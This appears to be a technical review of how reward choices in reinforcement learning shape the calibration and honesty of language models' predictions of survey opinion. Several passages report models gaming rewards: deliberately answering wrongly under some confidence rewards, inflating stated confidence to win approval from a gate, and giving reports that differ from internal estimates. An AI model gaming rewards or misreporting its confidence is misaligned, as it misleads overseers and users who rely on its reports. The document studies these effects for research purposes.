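The stand-in is exact in one simple case. A policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence gives each output a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. If the reference model's reports follow a bell curve around 0.5 with variance $v$, and the penalty is the squared gap, the policy's reports follow a bell curve too. Its center is the weighted average above, with a weight of $\beta/(2v)$. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points and $\beta=0.005$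 give the weight of 0.25. If the reference model's reports varied by only 5 points, the same $\beta$ would pull the center to 0.60. A coefficient that looks small can therefore matter a good deal when the reference model nearly always gives the same number. (A real penalty covers the whole text of a rollout, including any reasoning, so these figures are a rough guide.)

How the penalty shifts the model's answers depends on the reference model. If the reference model exaggerates majorities, as most of the untrained models in Skobelev and colleagues' tests did, the penalty favors exaggeration.

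*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* describes training with neither this penalty nor the division, in order to preserve the scoring rule's incentives. The penalty seems to be the less serious problem. Bereket and Leskovec kept a KL penalty with $\beta=0.001$ in their gene experiments, and the models trained without the division were still well calibrated. For the reference model with a spread of 10 points, that coefficient would give 0.69. The penalty may also help preserve the model's general ability, much of which was lost in a cross-entropy run by Arabi and colleagues that had no penalty. A developer who wants to preserve both general ability and the scoring rule's incentives can lower $\beta$ late in training and check whether the reports change.

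### Skill scores and clipping

A survey result that is easy to predict earns everyone a good score. To allow for this, weather forecasters often use skill scores, which compare a forecast with a reference forecast:

$$\frac{S_{\text{forecast}}-S_{\text{reference}}}{S_{\text{optimal}}-S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The result is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecast no better than the reference. The *SimBench* scale has the same two fixed points, with a uniform guess as the reference.

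Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the score they are built from is proper, because the denominator depends on the outcome. In Example B, take the squared gap as the penalty and a uniform guess of 0.5 as the reference. The reference's penalty is 0.16 if the survey finds 0.9 and 0.04 if it finds 0.3. Dividing by these numbers makes an error of the same size count four times as much in the second case. A policy that believes 66% of the group says yes then maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.46, which predicts a majority for no.

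Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the problem shrinks for the Brier skill score when the averages cover many independent forecasts, because one outcome then hardly affects the denominator. This doesn't help much in reinforcement learning if the program computes a separate skill score for each question. Subtracting the reference's score without dividing avoids the problem, as does dividing by a constant that the developer fixes in advance.

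Different kinds of clipping have different effects. PPO and GRPO clip the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an output, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Bereket and Leskovec tested this on artificial data with ten updates per batch and found that, even with a very tight limit, GRPO without its division by the standard deviation of rewards had a calibration error of 0.005.

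Clipping the reported probabilities can reward false reports, depending on how it is done. Ye and colleagues raise the probability of the outcome that occurs to at least 0.1% before taking its logarithm. They prove that this breaks properness, as the 1% floor on percentages did earlier. The gain from misreporting is below 0.001, so it probably matters little in practice. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* limits probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. If the program clips the probability of yes and gives the remainder to no, the two still add up to one. A truthful report below 0.1% then scores the same as any other report below 0.1%, so the model gains nothing by switching to one.

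Clipping the reward itself is much worse. Suppose a developer caps the Brier penalty at 0.5 so that a single bad rollout can't dominate an update. In Example A, the truthful report of 70% then has an expected penalty of 0.276, while a report of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.15. Exaggerating lowers the expected penalty here because the cap removes the heavy loss that a "no" would otherwise bring.

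### Rewarding the worst-served group

For the three groups with yes shares of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, a shared report of 0.5 minimizes the average squared-gap penalty. The penalty at 0.5 is 0.16 for the first group and 0.04 for each of the others. A worst-group reward counts only the largest penalty, so it favors a report of 0.6, where the penalty is 0.09 for all three groups.

Between these lies a formula that Srewa and colleagues take from earlier work by Park and colleagues. If $r_g$ is the reward from group $g$ and $N$ the number of groups, the combined reward is

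$$\frac1\alpha\log\left(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha r_g}\right).$$

This becomes the plain average as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and the lowest reward as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity. With $\alpha=-10$ and the squared gap, the best report for the three groups is 0.56.

*APPA* modifies the formula by giving each group its own $\alpha_g$ between 0 and 1 and dropping the factor $1/\alpha$. A group's $\alpha_g$ is larger if its rewards have been low so far. A positive exponent on its own favors groups that already score well, so only the larger $\alpha_g$ protects a lagging group. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, *APPA* returns to the plain average. The weights on one question therefore depend on each group's rewards on all the others, and the best report on that question can change during training even if the policy's beliefs about it do not.

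A developer may want the model to report 0.6 because it treats no group much worse than another, and Srewa and colleagues chose their method for fairness. But if the groups are equally large, 50% of the pooled population says yes, so nobody should read 0.6 as an estimate of that share. If the prompt can name the group, the developer can reward the model's report for each group with a separate proper score, then combine the reports in whatever way seems fair.

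Survey noise also becomes a problem under a worst-group reward, because it affects which group determines the reward. The noise can make the reward depend more on the group with the fewest respondents, even if the policy predicts that group as well as any other.

### Adding an incentive that has nothing to do with the survey

The pull of the reference model is an example of a more general problem. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study an AI agent that reports its confidence before acting. The agent earns a strictly proper score for its report and a task reward if a gate approves the action, which is more likely when the reported confidence is high. They argue that the combined reward is not strictly proper if the gate responds to the report at all.

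Adding a bonus that depends only on the report makes a proper reward improper, unless the bonus is constant. Under a proper reward for a yes/no question, each report corresponds to a tangent line of a convex function, and the slope of that line is the reward for yes minus the reward for no. The bonus changes both rewards by the same amount, so it leaves every slope unchanged. The slopes determine the convex function up to a constant, so the new reward can be proper only if the bonus is the same for every report.

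The size of the distortion depends on how steep the bonus is. Let $q$ be the true probability of success, $g(p)$ the chance of approval after a report of $p$, $a$ the reward for approval and $c$ the weight on the squared gap. For a small, smooth bonus, Lovén and colleagues find a best report of approximately

$$q+\frac{a}{2c}\,g'(q).$$

For the reference penalty above, the formula gives 0.65, close to the exact 0.66. In survey prediction, the objective might also include a bonus of 0.05 times the share the model reports for the most popular answer, perhaps because users like decisive predictions. This bonus would move a report of 0.70 to 0.725. Under the logarithmic score, the factor $1/2$ becomes $q(1-q)$, so a given bonus shifts the report least when $q$ is near 0 or 1.

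With a sharp threshold, the agent inflates its report whenever the reward $a$ exceeds $c$ times the squared distance from its belief to the threshold. For a threshold of 0.8 and $c=1$, an agent that believes 0.7 inflates for any reward above 0.01, while one that believes 0.5 needs a reward above 0.09. An agent whose belief is far below the threshold, or already above it, may still report truthfully. Losing strict properness means that a false report scores at least as well as the truth for at least one belief, but not necessarily for every belief.

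Lovén and colleagues make the larger claim that an agent can't be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous at the same time. This holds only if, on some tasks, the most useful action's chance of success is below the threshold. As they acknowledge, it also requires calibration on every single task. Suppose half the tasks succeed 70% of the time and half 90%. An agent that reports 80% for all of them is calibrated in the usual averaged sense and always clears an 80% threshold, but its reports don't help anyone tell the tasks apart.

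The most important assumption in the paper's model is that the task reward is never negative and doesn't depend on whether the action succeeds, so the agent has nothing to lose from approval. Without that assumption, the conflict can disappear. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and an approved action earns 0.2 if it succeeds and loses 0.8 if it fails. Approval is then worth $q-0.8$ on average, where $q$ is the agent's true confidence that the action will succeed, so the agent wants approval exactly when $q$ is above the threshold. This payment is itself a proper score, so adding it to a strictly proper score gives a total that is still strictly proper. The perturbation argument is sound for a bonus that doesn't depend on outcomes, but it doesn't rule out every useful gate.

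An incentive to distort does not establish that training will find the distorted report. Lovén and colleagues prove, for one family of policies under the Brier score, that gradient training can't settle on the truthful report. Their experiments used best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of several outputs without changing the model. If inflation does occur, detecting it takes a lot of data. Their bound guarantees that about 2,400 outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of 5 percentage points with 5% error rates.

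One of their remedies is to use one model to act and another, rewarded only with the proper score, to report the confidence. This applies directly to opinion prediction. A developer who wants decisive or well-written answers about a group could train one model to produce the percentages using only a proper reward, and give the style bonus to a second model that writes the surrounding text.

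## What improper rewards do to calibration

So far, a distorted report has meant one with the highest expected reward, but a trained model may not actually give such reports. Calibration is a practical way to check, because we can compare the model's percentages with survey results without knowing what the model believes.

### Measuring calibration from survey results

A policy is calibrated if, across all the cases where it reports 30% for an answer, the observed share of that answer averages 30%. The observed share may be 10% in one case and 50% in another.

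To measure this, treat each answer to each question as one item. Sort the items into bins by reported share, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compare the average report in each bin with the average observed share. The expected calibration error weights the bins by size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_b-\bar o_b\bigr|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of items in bin $b$, $n$ is the total number of items, and $\bar p_b$ and $\bar o_b$ are the average reported and observed shares in the bin.

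Small surveys distort this measure less than they distort a distance, because their sampling errors partly cancel in the average. Suppose a bin holds 100 questions whose true shares have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 50 respondents per question, the standard error of the average observed share is below 2 points. Because the formula takes absolute values, even a perfectly calibrated policy would show an error of about 1.3 points in that bin.

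Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. If a policy overstates the share of people who give middle answers and understates the share at the ends of the scale, a bin that mixes the two may look well calibrated. Binning the most popular, rare and middle answers separately would help reveal these errors.

A calibrated policy need not be informative. In the earlier example of a hundred indistinguishable questions, reporting 66% every time is perfectly calibrated but says nothing about how the questions differ. A proper score captures both properties. If $m(p)$ is the average observed share among questions that received the report $p$, the expected squared gap splits into

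$$\mathbb{E}(o-p)^2=\mathbb{E}\bigl(p-m(p)\bigr)^2+\mathbb{E}\bigl(o-m(p)\bigr)^2.$$

The first term is the calibration error, squared, and the second is the spread of results among questions with the same report.

### Why a strictly proper reward leads to calibration

If a policy has the highest possible average reward under a strictly proper reward, then for every report $r$ it gives, the observed shares on the questions with that report must average $r$. If they averaged a different value $m$, changing those reports to $m$ would raise the average reward on those questions by the score divergence $d(r,m)$, which is positive whenever $m$ differs from $r$.

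The argument changes only the numbers that the policy writes, so a small model that lumps many different questions together can still be calibrated. The proof does require that the policy can change one reported number without changing the others, which a network with shared parameters may not be able to do. A simple case is a model that can state only certain values, such as round numbers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that suitable proper rewards then favor one of the two values on either side of the truth. A model that writes only multiples of ten could be off by almost ten points, or by up to five under the Brier score.

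Stopping training early can also leave a model noticeably miscalibrated, even if the remaining loss is small. If changing the reported numbers could lower the average squared gap by at most 0.01, the average calibration error can be up to the square root of 0.01, or 10 percentage points.

The proof covers only the questions on which the policy is rewarded, so it doesn't extend to new ones. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, fine-tuned six small models with the sum of cross-entropy and the Brier score on 12,800 multiple-choice items. For items with crowd labels, the target was the distribution of those labels. More than half of the test items came from sources absent from training. On test items that had an answer, the gap between the models' confidence in their top option and their accuracy ranged from 0.069 to 0.137. The least accurate model had the smallest gap. Their own design runs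 the same layers up to eight times before answering, and its calibration improved only until the third pass. After that, its confidence kept rising even when its answers no longer changed. A proper loss can therefore leave calibration errors of around ten percentage points on new questions, and an experiment on improper rewards has to separate those from errors that the reward causes.

### The errors to expect

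By the same reasoning, an improper reward should cause miscalibration. An optimal policy gives the best-scoring report for each set of questions it can't tell apart, and the calibration gap is the difference between that report and the set's average observed share. On the hundred questions, total variation leads to a report of 0.9 and a gap of 24 points.

Real uncertainty usually covers a range of shares, not just two possible results. Suppose that on a batch of indistinguishable questions, a rare answer's share $s$ averages 5% and has a density proportional to $(1-s)^{18}$, and treat all the other answers as one. The share is usually below 5% but exceeds 10% on about one question in seven. The best report is 3.6% under total variation or Wasserstein distance, 4.0% under squared Hellinger distance and 2.9% under reverse KL. All of these understate the minority and overstate the majority.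 Reverse KL has the largest error here, although total variation had a larger error than reverse KL in Example B.

Total variation can also understate a majority. If the yes share is 0.55 on 60% of the questions and 0.95 on the rest, the average is 0.71. The best report is then 0.55 under total variation and 0.79 under reverse KL. The direction of the error under total variation depends on which side of the median has the longer tail. Because shares can't go below 0% or above 100%, the longer tail tends to extend toward the middle when opinion is lopsided, which makes exaggeration the more likely error.

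On an ordered scale, a policy may know that a group leans strongly to one side without knowing which. Suppose the group splits 80/10/10 on 40% of the questions, 10/10/80 on another 40%, and 10/80/10 on the remaining 20%.

| | First answer | Middle answer | Last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average observed share, and best report under the Cramér distance | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Best report under the Wasserstein distance | 10% | 80% | 10% |
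| A best report under total variation (others tie) | 45% | 10% | 45% |

A model trained with the Wasserstein distance would describe these groups as largely agreeing on the middle answer, which only 24% choose on average. Training with total variation causes the opposite error. Both results hold for any survey large enough to make sampling noise negligible.

Under the absolute gap, an optimal policy's calibration error can't exceed its average error. The policy reports the median of the possible results, and the mean can't differ from the median by more than the average distance from the median. If the policy misses yes-or-no surveys by 10 points on average, its calibration error is at most 10 points.

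### When the benchmark uses the same distance

Researchers often score opinion models with the same distances that developers use as rewards. Meister and colleagues define distributional alignment by total variation, and Elle uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and the Jensen–Shannon distance for the rest. The table compares two models on the hundred questions of Example B. Neither model can tell the questions apart, so both have the same information. Lower is better in every row.

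| Measure | Calibrated model, reports 0.66 | Exaggerating model, reports 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation or Wasserstein distance | 0.288 | **0.240** |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.275 | **0.218** |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (base 2) | **0.076** | 0.118 |
| Squared gap | **0.086** | 0.144 |
| Calibration error | **0.00** | 0.24 |

The first two measures rank the exaggerating model higher. The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't, because it favors only a slight exaggeration.

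Adding questions to such a benchmark only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Interviewing more people per question removes the distortion from sampling noise, but the table already assumes very large surveys, so the distortion it shows would remain. The problem is negligible when the models' uncertainty is small. If the possible yes shares are 0.7 and 0.6 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, exaggerating improves total variation by only 0.008. A benchmark lead much larger than that probably reflects better predictions, while a lead of one or two hundredths between similar models could come from distortion.

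*Speak vs. Know* (2026) similarly points out that a high alignment score shows only that two distributions have similar shapes. Benchmark designers can guard against misleading rankings by publishing a proper score and the calibration bins alongside their usual distance. Both can be computed from reports they have already collected.

### Experiments on questions with one right answer

Most of the measured evidence comes from models that answer a question and state how confident they are. This setup resembles Example A because the reward compares a probability with a single outcome.

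In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second received the same reward minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and deleted some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often had to answer under uncertainty.

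| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims certainty has a calibration error of 0.37. The correctness-trained model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the Brier term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy. Prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model reached 0.09 without such reasoning.

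These results show what happens when the reward ignores confidence. A correctness reward gives the same score whatever confidence the model states, so reporting its true confidence scores no better than reporting any other. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of a distance that scores a false report strictly better than a true one.

Combining the correctness reward with the Brier score works because the answer most likely to be right still has the highest expected reward. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports that probability truthfully, it gets an average reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. With a logarithmic score instead, the average reward for a truthful report is below zero when $p$ is below about 0.65, so the model can do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence near zero.

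Tan and colleagues found that models learn to make deliberate errors. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with 13 rewards on four datasets. Under the Brier or logarithmic score alone, accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the weight of the Brier term is doubled, deliberate errors earn more reward than real attempts whenever the chance of answering correctly, $p$, is below one half. With this weighting, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest HotpotQA questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest, a much smaller relative loss. A policy that predicts surveys can't exploit this, because its predictions don't change how people answered.

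Their other result carries over better. Tan and colleagues built strictly proper rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Under one of these, a model whose true chance of success is 70% loses 0.130 by claiming 90% and 0.047 by claiming 50%. Under the Brier score the two losses are equal. With perfect training the difference wouldn't matter, because all of these rewards favor the truth. In practice, the models became less overconfident as the rewards penalized overconfidence more heavily. This held across three models and four datasets, with one exception that the researchers attribute to badly formatted output. So when training is imperfect, two proper rewards can leave errors in different directions. Tan and colleagues also point out that an existing reward, based on the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed accuracy, is improper, but they didn't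 test it.

Reports with several options come closer to a survey prediction. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B give several answers in one output, each with its own confidence. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. If only one answer can be right, the confidences must total no more than 1. True probabilities satisfy that limit, so the limit doesn't penalize honesty.

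On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, sets of three answers contained 0.77 correct answers on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. The first answer was less accurate, though, at 43% against 55%. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for the chance that the set contains at least one correct answer. That is not enough for a survey prediction, which must also get the split between answers right. If two mutually exclusive answers each have a 40% chance, reporting 60% and 20% gives the correct total of 80% but the wrong split.

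With Ye and colleagues' news-searching forecaster, we can separate poor information from poor reporting. Under a proper score, its expected loss relative to an ideal forecaster is the sum of an *information gap*, from evidence it didn't find, and a *reporting gap*, from stating something other than what its evidence supports. In Example B, a report of 0.9 has an information gap of 0.086 and a reporting gap of 0.058, so two fifths of this loss comes from misreporting.

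Training GLM-4.5-Air with the Brier score on 1,028 past events lowered its Brier penalty on new events from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. The researchers swapped the evidence that different versions of the model had gathered and found that it had improved at both finding evidence and interpreting it. All the versions used proper scores, so this study doesn't compare distances either. The closest controlled test of a distorted incentive is still the comparison of GRPO runs with and without division by the standard deviation, which caused severe overconfidence in otherwise identical runs.

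### What studies of opinion data have measured

*Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses an improper distance both to train and to evaluate a model of opinion. Its method, Evi-DA, retrieves up to ten related questions from the World Values Survey, along with the country's answers to them. The model first identifies the values each answer option expresses, such as religiosity or support for gender equality, and then writes a percentage for each option. The largest part of its GRPO reward, with a weight of 0.45, is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these percentages and the survey results. The rest of the reward is for identifying the values correctly and formatting the output validly.

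On 2,203 questions from Pew's global surveys, training lowered the average divergence across six models from 0.18 to 0.16. On 200 newer questions about topics such as music and technology, it fell from 0.24 to 0.23, and for two of the six models it rose. A baseline trained with a KL loss did worse, at 0.24 and 0.30 on the two sets, but it used token probabilities and had no retrieved evidence, so the comparison is weak evidence about the losses. Pham and colleagues evaluated the predicted percentages only by their divergence. The earlier calculations suggest that this reward would distort the reports only slightly, by about 3 points in Example B. If the researchers kept GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, that division could matter more than the distance used in the reward.

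Luo and colleagues held more constant by training the same base models on World Values Survey answers in several ways. The scores below are their Wasserstein-based alignment scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four levels of detail in the description of the person.

| Training | Alignment score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.0 |
| Most common answer only | 79.8 |
| Reward equal to the answer's observed share | 80.3 |
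| KL loss on the observed shares | 84.2 |
| ACE-Align, their own method | 85.7 |

The two methods that favor a single answer did worst, as the theory would suggest. But on Qwen3-8B, training on the most common answer alone raised the score from 78.7 to 79.4. ACE-Align trains first on the most common answer and then on absolute differences between shifts in cumulative shares. Neither stage rewards the mean belief, yet ACE-Align has the highest score. It may well predict opinions better, but a Wasserstein score doesn't measure whether its percentages are calibrated.

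Of these studies, only *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* trained the same model on opinion data with both a proper distance (forward KL) and an improper one (Wasserstein). It compared the resulting distances but did not check calibration, so the effect of an improper distance on the calibration of opinion reports is derived rather than measured.

The derivation does give a rough ceiling on miscalibration for the Wasserstein distance. The fine-tuned models in that study had average distances of about 0.1 on OpinionQA. If a policy trained to the Wasserstein optimum predicts at least that well, its cumulative shares should be miscalibrated by no more than about 10 percentage points on average. The actual miscalibration is probably well below that, because it reaches the ceiling only when every error on a set of questions is in the same direction.

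### An experiment that would measure the effect

The missing experiment would train copies of one model on the same survey questions and change only the distance used in the reward. The proper rewards would be Brier and Cramér, and the improper ones would be total variation, Wasserstein distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Every copy would state percentages and train with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards or penalizing divergence from the reference model. Because the distances have different scales, the learning rate would need to be tuned separately for each copy. Several runs per reward would show how much the results vary by chance.

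The test would use questions that the model had never seen for any group. Researchers would sort the reports into calibration bins, separately for popular, rare and middle answers, and resample whole questions to estimate the uncertainty. Any miscalibration under the Brier or Cramér reward would reflect limited data, capacity or optimization. Any additional miscalibration under the other rewards would come from the distance they use.

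Varying the number of respondents behind each training target would also make the result easier to interpret. The program could draw 1, 5 or 50 respondents from the full survey, with a fresh draw for each target. Under the proper rewards, the average report should stay the same at every sample size, although training would be noisier with smaller samples. With one respondent, the copy trained with total variation should move toward the most popular answer, and the copy trained with Wasserstein distance should move toward the median answer, even when the median is the least popular answer. If neither does, something in training prevents the model from following the incentive, and the derived errors overstate the practical risk. Jensen–Shannon divergence should produce a clear distortion with one respondent, but its effect may be hard to distinguish from that of the Brier reward with full surveys.

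## Whether the report matches what the model believes

Reports are calibrated if they match survey results on average, and honest if they match what the model believes. Suppose a model can tell which of the hundred questions from Example B have a yes share of 0.9 and which have 0.3, but reports the average, 0.66, for all of them. Its reports are perfectly calibrated but don't match its beliefs about the individual questions. A model that believes the average share is 0.80 and reports 0.80 is honest, but its report is 14 points too high.

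Measuring honesty therefore requires evidence of belief besides the report. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, poses related questions in several ways and checks for consistent answers. Larger models pass these consistency checks more often.

### Two meanings of belief

A person whose pay depends on their Brier score has a reason to report their true beliefs, because they want the money. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that this doesn't work on a language model. We can promise it a payment in the prompt, but it can't receive the money and may not care about it.

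A training reward doesn't depend on the model wanting anything, because the optimizer makes high-scoring reports more probable and so selects a disposition to give them. Lovén and colleagues make this point about the inflated confidence reports they study, where the optimal report is the same for a rational agent and for a network trained by gradient descent. The best reports and calibration errors derived so far, including those in the example of the hundred indistinguishable questions, also require only a disposition.

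On one view, a model misreports its belief only if it has an internal representation of the group's opinion that differs from what it writes. Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements for calling such a representation a belief. It should be accurate where we expect the model to know the answer, coherent across logically related claims, and uniform across topics, and the model should use it to produce its outputs. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

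Other accounts of belief don't require looking inside the model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On that account, a report is dishonest if it doesn't fit the rest of the model's behavior.

Smolin and Wilder (*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026) tested how well a single belief explains a model's behavior. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. They inferred one hidden number per case from some of the answers, then used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order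 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the hidden number, especially in capable models.

That is reassuring about ordinary models, but the method uses the stated probabilities to set the scale of the hidden number, so if training had inflated all of those probabilities, the hidden number would be inflated too. The bets could still reveal this inflation. A bet that wins 1 if a random member of the group says yes and loses 4 otherwise breaks even at 80%. A model that reports 90% but declines this bet is acting as if its belief were lower.

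### A shifted estimate or a distorted report

Suppose training with total variation has moved a policy's report on the hundred questions from 0.66 to 0.90. The network's internal estimate may have moved to 0.90 as well. Or the estimate may still be 0.66, and later computation changes it to 0.90 in the report. The reward is the same in both cases because it depends only on the report.

A shifted estimate would make the model's answers to related questions less accurate, but the model wouldn't be hiding anything. The estimate may not even be a false belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that beliefs, unlike other representations, are correct or incorrect according to whether they are true. Whether an internal value of 0.90 is correct depends on what it represents, since 0.90 is the median of the possible shares but not their mean.

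The choice of distance may affect whether the policy keeps an accurate estimate of group opinion. With one respondent, the best report under squared Hellinger distance changes smoothly with the group's share, so the policy needs an accurate estimate of that share to compute it. Under total variation, the policy needs to know only which answer is most popular, so the reward gives it no incentive to distinguish a 55% majority from a 95% majority. This is an argument from incentives, and the experiments below don't test it.

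A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's internal activations. Training one on survey results and comparing its output with the report can mislead. On the hundred questions, a probe trained this way with squared error would give the average result, 0.66, even if the network's own estimate had moved to 0.90. It would be better to train the probe on prompts that state the share, then apply it to questions where the model has to estimate it. Researchers could also alter the activations that the probe reads and check whether the model's answers change to match.

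Probe studies show that networks can contain information that doesn't reach their answers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to read three labels describing the capabilities a query requires. The probes got all three right for 94% of queries, while the model itself, given four examples, did so for 68%. This gap isn't evidence of dishonesty, because the probes were trained for the task and the model had no incentive to answer wrongly. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found that whether a mathematics problem is solvable and whether the model will say it is solvable correspond to different directions in the model's activations, which is the kind of separation a distorted report would need.

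Probe results also depend on when the probe is applied. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models' numerical ratings of their emotional states mostly matched probe readings taken after the question, because the question changed the state. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes agreed best with a model's stated reasons once the model had written out its reasoning. A probe applied just before the model writes a percentage might therefore detect the answer the model plans to report rather than an earlier estimate. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) asks its direct questions in separate runs and analyzes the answers apart from the probe readings to avoid mixing the two kinds of evidence.

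If training distorted only the model's answers in the trained format, its bets and its answers to differently worded questions should still reflect its estimate of 0.66. They should move too if the estimate has shifted, but they could also move because training taught the model to exaggerate in every format. Agreement between formats therefore doesn't prove that the estimate has shifted.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) compared agents' answers with a line of text in which they stated their current belief. When agents had enough evidence but answered wrongly, the belief line already excluded the true answer in 71 to 97% of cases. At most one wrong answer per model contradicted a correct belief line. This suggests that the errors came more from wrong beliefs than from answers that misreported them. On one group of tasks, however, a baseline agent gave most of its premature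 answers while its belief line still listed several possibilities. The belief line is also model output, so training can distort it too.

Researchers could test whether the model kept its information about group opinion by briefly retraining it with a Brier reward. A quick return from 0.90 to 0.66 would be weak evidence, since the model could just learn to replace one number with the other. A better test would use groups with yes shares of 55% and 95% for which the model had learned to report 100%. If a little retraining on some of these groups let the model tell apart others that were not used in the retraining, the information must have survived. If the model needed as much data as one starting from scratch, the information was probably lost.

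### Models that describe what they can't sample

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o a distribution such as 70% A and 30% B and asked it to draw one outcome. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Across five targets and eight ways of asking for a sample, the average total variation distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked the model to describe the distribution instead, the distance was 0.03.

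The same gap appeared on 100 OpinionQA questions. Pooling the answers of 100 simulated respondents gave a distance of 0.46 from the Pew results, while asking once for the population's percentages gave 0.22.

The sampling failure is not dishonesty. In the synthetic tests the prompt stated the distribution, so the model had no hidden information to misreport. The model was also bad at picking random numbers, choosing 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 100. And someone who answers a survey as one member of a group makes no claim about the rest, so *Emulate or Estimate?* treats imitating respondents and estimating their distribution as separate tasks. On the opinion questions, the errors of the two methods were almost uncorrelated, so the sampling failure has little to do with the model's information about a question.

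Much of the problem comes from training, so "inability" isn't quite the right word either. Jang and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning and found that the average distance rose from 0.19–0.20 to 0.34–0.54. In the OLMo-2 family, it rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further pretraining on code didn't have this effect in another family, and training on samples can reverse much of the damage, as described earlier. The models seem to have learned to give the single best answer, which is what a reward for the most popular answer teaches.

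*Speak vs. Know* calls a model's stated percentages its "knowledge" and its answer-token probabilities its "behavior". The two favored different answers on 37% of World Values Survey questions. The label "knowledge" is reasonable for a model that nobody has trained on stated percentages, but an improper reward would distort those percentages. Making the two agree doesn't make a model honest about the group, either. Blending them raised agreement on the top answer from 72% to 96%, but increased the average distance from the human results from 0.288 to 0.338.

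### Which distortions can be undone

If a policy gives the best report under a known reward, a user may be able to work backwards to its belief. In Example A, the squared-Hellinger report $r$ is proportional to the square of each share, so taking square roots and rescaling recovers the share:

$$q=\frac{\sqrt r}{\sqrt r+\sqrt{1-r}}.$$

Inverting a report of 0.845 recovers a belief of 0.70. The same method works with more than two answers, but it needs precise reports. A policy that believes 3.9% of a group holds an opinion would report 0.16%, and if it rounds to whole percentages, it would report every share below about 6.6% as 0%. The Jensen–Shannon report in Example A can also be inverted, but the total variation report can't, because it is 100% for every majority from 51 to 99%.

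When the policy is uncertain about the group's share, this correction still recovers the mean belief if the reward uses one respondent. With two or more respondents, the report also depends on how spread out the possible shares are, so the mean belief generally can't be recovered from the report alone. In Example B, the mean belief is 0.66 and the best squared-Hellinger report for a large survey is 0.693, but a policy certain that the share is 0.693 would report the same number. Applying the one-respondent formula to this report would give 0.60, which is further from the mean belief than the uncorrected report is.

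Under total variation, the ambiguity is much greater. A median of 0.9 is compatible with mean beliefs from about 0.45 to 0.95.

A developer can instead replace each report with the average survey result for all questions that received that report. This restores calibration, but the corrected reports may still not match the model's beliefs. Suppose half of the 0.90 reports come from a policy that is certain of 0.90, and the other half come from the uncertain belief in Example B. The correction changes them all to 0.78, which is right on average but matches neither belief.

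### What one distribution leaves out

A model that reports an even split might be certain that half the group says yes, or it might be certain that the group is unanimous but consider yes and no equally likely. Its expected share of yes answers is 0.5 in both cases, so even a strictly proper reward leads to the same report.

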